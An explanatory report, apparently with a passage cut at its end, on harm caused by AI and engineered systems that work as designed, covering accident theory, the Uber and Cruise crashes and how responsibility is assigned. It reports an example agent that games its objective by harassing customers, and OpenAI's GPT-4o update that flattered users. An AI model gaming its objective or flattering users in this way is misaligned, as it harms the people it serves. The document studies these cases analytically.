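# Harm from AI Systems That Work as Designed, and Who Is Held Responsible

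## What it means for an AI system to cause harm while working as designed

Harm without malfunction is harm that a system causes while all its parts behave as their makers specified or built them to. The idea is older than artificial intelligence (AI). A drug, for example, still has side effects at the correct dose. AI systems now read medical scans, sort job applications, recommend videos and answer questions for very large numbers of people, and they cause some of this harm. People can lose their health, a job or an income even though nothing broke and nobody hacked the system, and it is hard to say who, if anyone, should answer for the result.

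*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes two Google incidents from November 2024. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The chatbot's reply looks like a malfunction, but as far as anyone has shown, the search engine was ranking pages by its new rules.

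Nobody knows how common the second type is. Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and were able to match 1,901 of them to company filings. Among those, they counted 796 "system failures" and 169 "social system harms", such as damage to the supply of news or to democratic processes. These categories don't separate malfunction from normal operation, because "system failures" includes false or misleading output, which a chatbot can produce while running exactly as its training shaped it.

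### Five ways a system can do harm

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many accidents happen "even when everything in a system works as intended". They draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that developed around aircraft, reactors and other complex machinery. Its practitioners distinguish a loss, the outcome to prevent, from a hazard, a state of the system that leads to a loss in bad surrounding conditions. Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system matches its specification, the stated description of what it must do and under what conditions. A system can pass that check and still fail validation, the check that it was the right system to build.

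Five cases are worth keeping apart:

1. A part fails. Salt degrades the sensors of an autonomous ship and the ship hits a crewed vessel, as in a scenario that Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, work through. This is ordinary malfunction.
2. The specification is wrong or incomplete. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent with instructions to reduce customer cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates until it is harassing people. The company asked for fewer cancellations and got them.
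3. The system runs in conditions that its specification does not cover. A self-driving car's vision model passes its tests in simulated fog, then meets a kind of fog that nobody simulated.
4. The makers foresaw the harm and accepted it as a cost. Doctors who prescribe chemotherapy know that patients will lose their hair.
5. Small harms add up over many uses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the audience of its ChatGPT chatbot at 500 million people a week in spring 2025. A flaw that hurt one user in ten thousand would have reached 50,000 people a week.

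The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The ship's sensor failure counts as a part failure if the sensors were rated for salt water, but as an incomplete specification if nobody thought to ask for that rating. Video recommendation belongs in two categories because the objective left something out and the damage became visible only at scale. According to *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), social media companies trained models to keep users engaged, and extremist content appears to be very engaging for some users.

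An AI agent may work perfectly for someone who deploys it to hurt people, but then it is easy to say who is to blame. This report concerns harm that nobody intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such harm "accidental", whether or not any component malfunctions.

### A screening tool that misses 500 people

In a hypothetical example, a company sells an AI tool that screens people for a disease. The company specifies that the tool has 95% sensitivity (it flags 95 of every 100 ill people) and 99% specificity (it clears 99 of every 100 healthy people). A health service uses it on 1,000,000 people, of whom 1% are ill.

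| | Tool raises an alarm | Tool gives the all-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Healthy | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

The tool is working within its specification when it misses 500 ill people and raises 9,900 false alarms. An alarm is slightly more likely to be wrong than right because healthy people outnumber ill people 99 to 1.

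The specification is a rate, so no single miss can violate it. The yearly total also varies by chance. With 10,000 ill people and a 5% miss rate, the expected number of misses is 500, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 22. A total of 530 would therefore be unremarkable, but 700 would mean that the tool or the population had changed.

The 500 missed patients result partly from a human choice, because a screening model usually produces a score and the developer or the health service picks the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. If a lower threshold gave 98% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the tool would miss 200 people instead of 500, but it would give false alarms to 29,700 healthy people instead of 9,900. That is 66 extra false alarms for every extra patient found, each leading to follow-up tests with their own costs and risks. Because the test is imperfect,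 only flagging everyone would guarantee that no patient is missed. So the 500 belong to the fourth case, harm that the makers foresaw and accepted. They also belong to the fifth, since any one person who gets the all-clear has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being ill.

Regulators disagree about whether such misses are malfunctions, and a single regulator's rules are not always consistent. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications "or otherwise perform as intended". Every claim on the label counts as a performance specification, so a tool labeled as catching 95% of cases still meets that specification when it misses 5%. Hospitals must still report a death to which a device may have contributed, and the rule lists "improper or inadequate design" and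 user error as causes separate from malfunction. Another US rule, on the surveillance of devices after sale, appears in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. It counts any deviation from a device's intended use as a device failure, which would classify some examples of the third case as failures.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains when companies must report serious incidents under the European Union's AI law. It describes a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or a system that falls short of the performance in its technical documentation. The 500 misses are within the documented performance, so they are not malfunctions by that second test. Yet the draft also lists "misclassifications" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions. One of its examples of indirect harm, which could describe any of the 500 misses,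 is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a doctor overlooks an illness.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as one in which the "development, use or malfunction" of a system leads to harm. Harm from normal use therefore counts, even if the system did not malfunction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adopts the same wording.

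### Three meanings of "as designed"

Unlike the screening tool, many learned systems have no number to meet. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, but in machine learning the developer writes an objective function, which is a formula that scores how well the model is doing. Training adjusts the model to improve that score, and nobody writes down the resulting behaviour.

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use. In a mailing-list post, *AI and safety*, the safety engineer Alexander (2018) credits the contrast between "revealed" and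 "ideal" to the AI company DeepMind and points out that the gap exists in all engineering. Machine learning just adds new ways to produce it.

"As designed" can mean as the makers intended, as training rewarded, or as the shipped product behaves. Amazon once built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of past hires. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". It malfunctioned if the design was to find strong candidates, but it worked as designed if the design was to find candidates like past hires, which is what the training rewarded. Rudner and Toner note that it is unclear how much Amazon used the tool. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

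A larger example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger "in ways that were not intended". OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Its explanation, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, was that it had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Measured against OpenAI's intentions, the model malfunctioned. Measured against its training, it plausibly did what the new mix of rewards encouraged. And as a product it ran normally, with no crash and no corrupted file. (The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and a company is not a neutral witness about its own product.)

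It is more useful to judge whether an AI system worked as designed by what its developer stated in writing or, if there is no such statement, by what its training rewarded. This standard lies between two definitions that work less well. If "as designed" means "as intended", nearly every harm that nobody wanted becomes a malfunction, leaving only the harms that makers knowingly accepted. If it means "as shipped", a learned model can hardly malfunction unless the hardware breaks. Applying the middle standard still takes some investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* observes that a reward function is part of the system and also encodes a goal from outside it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against blaming the objective before someone has traced the failure to specification, learning or execution.

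### The people involved, and what "responsible" means

Four parties come up repeatedly. The developer builds or trains the system. The deployer uses it in its own service or organisation. The user operates it or acts on its output. A bystander does none of these things but is still affected, like a pedestrian near a self-driving car. In the screening example, the company is the developer, the health service is the deployer and the doctors are users. The patients do not operate the tool, so they are closer to bystanders.

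An organisation can hold several roles or share a role with others. European law calls the party that supplies a system its provider, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that a company whose general-purpose model is built into another company's product is not the provider of that product. They also cite earlier findings that the people harmed are often third parties rather than users.

"Responsible" has several meanings too. Porter and colleagues adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart:

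- Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome. The party's contribution must be a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. It need not be the main cause.
- Role responsibility means having tasks or duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues hold that a fair duty must be clear, suited to its context, feasible and free of conflict with other duties. Expecting a person to take over a self-driving vehicle safely in under ten seconds is not feasible.
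- Answerability means that others can rightly ask someone to explain and justify what they did. The person must have been a cause, acted voluntarily, and been able to foresee the consequences.
- Moral blame requires all of that and one thing more: the person fell short of a duty or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect.
- Legal liability means that the law can impose a punishment or an order to pay compensation.

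On their account an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have duties, deserve blame or be liable.

Blame for the 500 missed cases depends partly on whether the tool caused harm, and that depends on what it replaced. If there was no screening before, all 10,000 ill people would have gone unflagged, so the tool left the 500 roughly where they already were, except for anyone who ignored a symptom because of the all-clear. If the tool replaced doctors who would have caught 200 of the 500, it is a cause of late treatment for those 200.

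The doctors who read the results are hard to blame, because they did not set the threshold and could not tell the 500 wrong all-clears from the 980,100 right ones. Porter and colleagues make nearly the same point about radiography, where a person may be responsible for acting on a system's diagnosis but not for the threshold used to produce it.

The company and the health service are in a different position. They chose freely and they knew the number, though not the names. They are answerable, and owe patients a reason for choosing 95%. Whether they also deserve blame depends on facts that the specification leaves out. Perhaps a better tool was on sale at the same price, or nobody told patients to come back if they developed symptoms. If they chose the best tool available, stated its limits honestly and planned for the misses, it seems right to say that nobody is to blame. Porter and colleagues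 criticise a UNESCO recommendation for implying that liability always follows from having a role in an AI system's life cycle, since harm can occur without any role-holder doing wrong. (Philosophers disagree about whether some such cases leave a "responsibility gap", a harm that seems to call for blame with no one who qualifies for it.)

de Kok, in *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, a post on medical ethics, discusses a similar worry with a reader. The reader compares unavoidable AI errors to the bruise that a correctly drawn blood sample can leave. de Kok accepts the comparison but asks what happens if such harms fall mostly on groups that are already badly treated. The screening numbers show why this matters. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 ill people belong to a minority, and 300 of the 500 misses fall on them. The tool then catches 70% of ill people in the minority and about 98% of everyone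 else, and the overall figure is still exactly 95%. Here the specification was incomplete, and "we accepted a 5% miss rate" is a much weaker answer.

Three legal terms recur in these disputes. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The claimant must show that the other party owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's failure to test rigorously for ways around a system's safeguards would be strong evidence of a breach. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, so every unit has it, even when each is made correctly. This concept suits software because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Courts use different tests to decide whether a 5% miss rate printed on the label is a defect.

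### Kinds of evidence

Accident theorists explain in general terms how losses occur when no part fails. Investigators and public inquiries reconstruct single events in detail, but one event cannot show how often such events happen. Researchers estimate rates by measuring systems in use, and they isolate causes through controlled experiments, usually in settings simpler than the real ones. Engineers have also tested methods for finding hazards before anyone gets hurt.

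The evidence on responsibility is more varied. Philosophers argue about who deserves blame, while psychologists record whom people actually blame, which can be someone else. Researchers use formal models to work out how different rules for sharing liability would change what developers, deployers and users do. Court decisions and legislation show who has to pay.

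## How accident theory explains losses when no part fails

An accident model is a general explanation of how accidents happen. Investigators often don't state which model they are using, but *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) points out that a model's assumptions shape the analysis and therefore its results. Older models assume that something broke or someone made a mistake, while newer ones also cover losses in which every part met its specification.

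### Dominoes and layers with holes

In the 1930s Heinrich pictured an injury as the last of five falling dominoes, after a person's social background, a personal fault such as forgetfulness, an unsafe act or condition, and the accident itself. In his model, removing any earlier domino prevents the injury.

Chains like this work well for broken parts in simple machines, but they have no natural beginning. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) illustrates this with an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot wanted the radio beacon Rozo, which the chart labelled R, and typed R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R was the code for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for how the pilot's plan led to the wrong entry, from a skipped cross-check to the lack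 of a world standard for navigation databases, and each is logically sufficient. An investigator who wants someone to blame will probably stop tracing the chain at the pilot.

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. Harm gets through when the holes line up. Some holes come from "active failures", the mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from "latent conditions", weaknesses that designers and managers create, sometimes years earlier. Reason adds that the decisions behind latent conditions need not be mistaken. According to Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, this is why he dropped his original term, "latent errors", on the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall.

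Layers of protection work best when they fail independently. If three checks each miss one dangerous case in ten, and their misses are unrelated, all three miss only 1 in 1,000. But if all three checks miss the same 2% of dangerous cases for a shared reason, at least 20 in 1,000 get through. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami once lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each. Three AI content filters trained on similar data could likewise all miss the same cases.

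Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. This criticism applies to the diagram but less to Reason's own view, since he wrote that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns. Larouzee and Le Coze also defend the model as more systemic than its critics acknowledge.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that two properties make some systems prone to accidents that nobody can foresee. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define them as follows:

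- Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand.
- Tight coupling means that parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest.

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow gives a university as an example of a complex but loosely coupled system, because someone else can take the class if a teacher is absent. A dam is tightly coupled, so when one component fails, others fail too. Perrow calls accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled "normal", by which he means inevitable rather than frequent.

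Adding safeguards may not help, because each one adds complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Control is also hard to organise, as a *Book Review* of Perrow's work explains, because unpredictable interactions call for operators who can act on their own, while tight coupling calls for central control. Looking back in *The Montreal Review*, Perrow concluded that a system with both features perhaps should not exist if it could cause a catastrophe.

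Another group of researchers thought this view too gloomy. They studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Reason reports that these organisations run on a normal hierarchy in quiet periods and hand control to the experts at the scene in an emergency. If so, these organisations avoid the conflict between local and central control.

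Dulac and colleagues reply that these cases support Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping planes far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. But they think Perrow was too pessimistic, since he treated redundancy (backup parts) as the only remedy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, loosen the coupling, or add protections such as lifeboats, which help regardless of why a ship sinks.

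The reply is convincing for air traffic control. It is less convincing for nuclear power plants, which Reason includes among the high-reliability organisations and which gave Perrow his theory in the first place. (Leveson is also not a neutral referee, as the paper goes on to recommend her own model.)

### Drift towards the boundary

While Perrow describes how a system is structured, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how the way people work within it changes over time. He models work as having three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers try to avoid economic failure and workers try to avoid too much work, and both pressures shift work towards the safety limit. Day-to-day variation in how people work eventually takes somebody past it.

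Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbours, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the crew each made sensible savings, but none could see how their decisions combined. He argues that if an extra precaution had prevented the immediate trigger, another trigger would probably have caused the accident later.

Layered defences can hide this drift, because breaking one has no visible effect while the others hold. People can also reduce the benefit of safety improvements by adjusting their behaviour. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for instance, may use up the extra margin by driving closer to the limit. Rasmussen therefore recommends making the boundary visible and letting people practise near it, rather than just adding margin.

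### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of losses, which depends on how the components work together. She describes an accident at a chemical plant in England in which the difference between reliability and safety mattered.

Leveson describes a plant accident in which no component failed. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all settings as they were. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did as specified. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water stayed at a trickle, the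 reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

Better parts would not remove the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each batch takes ten hours, and for five minutes of it the catalyst has been added but the cooling is still low. Suppose also that a genuine fault somewhere in the plant triggers the rule once in 100 batches, at a random moment. Those five minutes are 1/120 of the batch, so the reactor overheats about once in 12,000 batches even if the sensor and computer never fail. A second computer with the same rule would freeze the settings too. The remedy is to change the rule so that the cooling water reaches a safe level before the computer freezes the settings.

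Behaviour can also be safe but unreliable. Dulac and colleagues note that operators sometimes prevent accidents by ignoring a procedure that does not fit the situation. By contrast, the operators at Three Mile Island followed their instructions and the accident still happened.

### STAMP and the control of hazards

Leveson's model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. It starts from safety constraints, which are limits the system must stay within, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a controller as a person or machine that issues control actions to keep a process within its constraints. The controller relies on a process model, which is its picture of the current state of the process, and uses feedback to update it. A loss can follow if the process model is wrong, the feedback is late or missing, or nobody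 gave the controller the right constraint. In the English accident, for example, the computer had no constraint linking the cooling water to the catalyst.

Managers and regulators count as controllers too. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. While operators were warming up the reactor with ethylbenzene, the liquid reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust flare, which trapped the gas. Pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. According to Leveson's analysis, the safety features all worked as designed until the vessels burst.

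Everyone at the plant believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Early tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. So operators and designers had the same wrong understanding of the process. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right documents.

Missing feedback played a larger part in Walkerton, Canada, where contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report bacteria to the relevant ministries. (STPA, a method for finding such gaps in advance, builds on STAMP.)

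### What changes when the controller learns

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply STAMP to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They observe that older hazard analysis suits systems that behave predictably, do not learn and have explicitly programmed goals. AI can break all three conditions. An AI system can therefore operate exactly as its developer trained it and still create a hazard. This can happen in at least four ways.

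A system can cause harm even if no part fails when it uses a proxy in place of its goal. Kroll and colleagues cite a US model that used patients' healthcare costs to measure how ill they were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. In STAMP's terms, the controller had accurate feedback about costs when it needed feedback about illness.

A system's surroundings can change, as the catalyst did at Moerdijk. Such a change is harder to catch with a learned model, because the model's assumptions are spread through its training data and nobody has a full list of them. The Moerdijk engineers could at least have found their assumption in an old test report.

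People also adapt to the system. Kroll and colleagues note that people who back up automation become complacent. If a diagnostic tool misses 5% of ill patients, and a doctor who rechecks the patients it clears catches half of those misses, together they miss 2.5%. If an upgrade then cuts the tool's misses to 4%, but the doctor trusts it more and catches only a quarter of them, together they miss 3%, so the system does worse even though the tool improved.

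Finally, a system's outputs can affect its later inputs. Suppose a bank requires an estimated repayment rate of at least 85%, and its model estimates 80% for applicants from one town when the true rate is 92%. The bank rejects them all, so the next version of the model learns from data that contain no repayments from them to reveal the error. Feedback can also run between systems. Rasmussen cites computerised trading in the Wall Street turbulence of 1987 as a case where the effects of single decisions spread quickly and widely.

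### Why benchmark scores do not establish safety

The "AUC" in *Unsafe at any AUC* is the area under the curve, a common score for classifiers. For a medical classifier, it is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Kroll and colleagues argue that such scores, like benchmarks for bias, robustness and alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers want), describe one component of a system. They consider good results necessary but not enough to show that the whole system is safe, just as examining one valve cannot show whether a chemical plant is safe. Higher performance may even increase harm. For example, more accurate face recognition makes surveillance more effective.

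They trace past disasters to six organisational causes and look for counterparts in AI companies:

| Cause | Example from a past disaster | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Before the *Challenger* launch, NASA and its contractors failed to combine what different teams knew | Companies treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives | Business pressure at Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX | Targets reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
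| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety work on the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner | Companies ship test versions that others come to depend on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a stress test exposed a weakness | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe components in an unsafe system | At Chernobyl, components interacted dangerously while working as their designers had imagined | Developers leave safety to filters and guard models |
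| Passing responsibility down | Investigators blamed the pilots of Air France 447 | A nurse takes the blame for missing a chatbot's bad drug advice |

The table is a useful list of places to look, but it is weak evidence about causes because Kroll and colleagues chose organisations that had disasters. Many other organisations also rush, reward growth and dislike bad news, and measuring how much these habits raise the risk would require comparing the two groups.

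A defender of benchmarks could argue that testing a large model comes close to testing the system, because one model now does the work of many parts. Kroll and colleagues reply that such a model packs many components, inputs and human choices into one. They are right that the surrounding system still matters, including what the model is allowed to do and who checks it. But the more a company lets a model do alone, the more the results depend on the model's own tendencies. STAMP is not a substitute for studying those tendencies, and Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not try to address alignment.

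### Hindsight and blame

Critics often complain that system models can explain any accident once it has happened. Reason himself partly agreed. Larouzee and Le Coze report that he said any accident analysis was likely to reveal latent conditions, so finding some proves little.

The Chernobyl accident can be interpreted in very different ways. Reason writes that the operators violated procedures and switched off safety systems. Kroll and colleagues, who use the accident to illustrate three of their six causes, write that the operators insisted they had followed procedure and that investigators found no specific deviation.

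The best test of a system model is whether analysts can use it to find hazards before an accident. At Walkerton, anyone who mapped the feedback channels before the water was contaminated could have seen that a duty to report was missing. Trials can test whether analysts reliably find such gaps. False warnings are harder to identify, because a hazard that has not yet caused an accident may still be real. A long period without accidents also does not refute Perrow's theory, under which normal accidents are inevitable but can be rare.

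Leveson and Reason both leave room for holding people responsible when the whole system caused the harm. Leveson wants investigators to look past blame because they tend to stop once they find a culprit, but in STAMP each controller still has a responsibility, the authority to act on it and some form of accountability. Reason wants organisations to agree on a line between blameless and blameworthy acts. He cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, which leaves about 10% that may not have been. He also points out that managers benefit from blaming individuals because it draws attention away from the institution.

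People still blame each other when nobody analyses the system. After Lake Peigneur in Louisiana drained into a salt mine, Texaco, which ran an oil rig there, and Diamond Crystal, which ran the mine, blamed each other, according to encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents*. Analysing the system would have meant asking what each company knew and whom it could have warned. The answers would not settle who deserves blame, but nobody could judge that fairly without them.

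### How often such losses happen

None of these models gives an accident rate. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, and she considers the probabilities unknowable. She writes that most software-related accidents happen while the software is doing what its engineers intended. Even if that is right, it is a share of accidents and cannot be used to predict how many will happen per year or per million uses.

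Investigators attribute 70–80% of accidents to human error, but that figure can mislead. Rasmussen and Leveson both point out that workers hardly ever follow written procedures exactly. An investigator can therefore nearly always find a broken rule, whether or not breaking it contributed to the accident.

In the reactor example, an analyst can use theory to identify the five dangerous minutes. To calculate that one batch in 12,000 would have an accident, the analyst would also have to measure the length of a batch and the frequency of faults at the plant.

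## What accident investigations and public inquiries found

Official investigators have to stop tracing causes at some point and publish their findings. This section covers two crashes of self-driving cars in the United States and a scandal at a Dutch benefits office. In each case, it is only partly right to say that the software did what its makers told it to do.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main public account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

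Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which was still in development. On routes that Uber had mapped in advance, the system was supposed to do all the driving, at up to 45 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel with instructions to watch the road, keep a foot above the brake and take over in an emergency. Three design choices turned out to matter:

- The system predicted an object's path from its type and its past positions. When it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions. It treated objects of unknown type as stationary, and it had no provision for pedestrians who set out to cross away from a crosswalk.
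- If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the system held off for one second without alerting the operator. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms. If the crash was still unavoidable within those limits after the second had passed, the system sounded an alert and slowed gently. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.
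- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not rank conflicting commands.

The car's data give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
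| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins |
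| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and gentle slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. She was walking steadily across the road, but each time the system relabeled her, it discarded the record of her movement.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than the late recognition. By a rough calculation from the speeds in the table, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach its own maximum. Braking immediately within that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 32 and 35 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of her, if the brakes had responded instantly.

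Volvo simulated what its disabled system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, then drove a real XC90 at a dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

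The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The evidence against Uber was substantial. Its operators regularly encountered jaywalkers, and the company trained them with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, but its software did not account for jaywalking. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings before the crash.

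Meyer (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. The local prosecutor had a conflict of interest from earlier work with Uber, so a neighbouring county's attorney reviewed the case. In a letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, without giving reasons, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

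Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports both sides' arguments. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on a different phone, and that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only". Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", for an operator who absorbs blame for a system they barely control, fits Vasquez only in part, because she could have stopped the car even though she had no say in the design.

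The braking worked as designed. Uber had specified the delay and the gentle slowdown, the car had no relevant mechanical defect, and the driving system reported no failures. The system also discarded old positions as designed. But "worked as designed" describes the classification poorly, because Uber wanted the system to recognise pedestrians and it did not do so for more than five seconds.

Vasquez wasn't following her instructions either. If the operator counts as part of the safety system, as she did in Uber's plan, part of that system failed. But the NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so the plan depended on her staying attentive while monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

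### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). Cruise commissioned two reports and later filed them with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the crash.

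After any collision, a Cruise car was supposed to estimate where the impact had occurred and how severe it was, then choose how to stop. It could make an emergency stop on the spot or, for less severe collisions, pull over in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic.

The pedestrian had entered a crosswalk against the signal. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, where she landed 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before contact, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped.

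At the moment of impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg. The system therefore recorded a collision on the car's side and initiated a pullover. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled that lane's edge, so the system did not classify the position as a stopping place. The car set off again with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped for good only because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the system classified as a loss of driving capability.

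Exponent blamed the first impact on the Nissan. A human driver who began reacting as the pedestrian landed would have needed 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond and at least another 1.1 to brake, but only 0.78 seconds were available. Exponent found that the root cause of the dragging was the self-driving car's misreading of the impact as a side collision, and that the map error was a contributing factor. It added that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

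The same analysis in the Cruise filing reports no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, although the system misread the collision and the map was mislabelled. Exponent seems to use "fault" for a component that breaks or raises an error. In the ordinary sense, the map was defective, since it was supposed to show where the lane ended, and the collision detector gave a wrong result.

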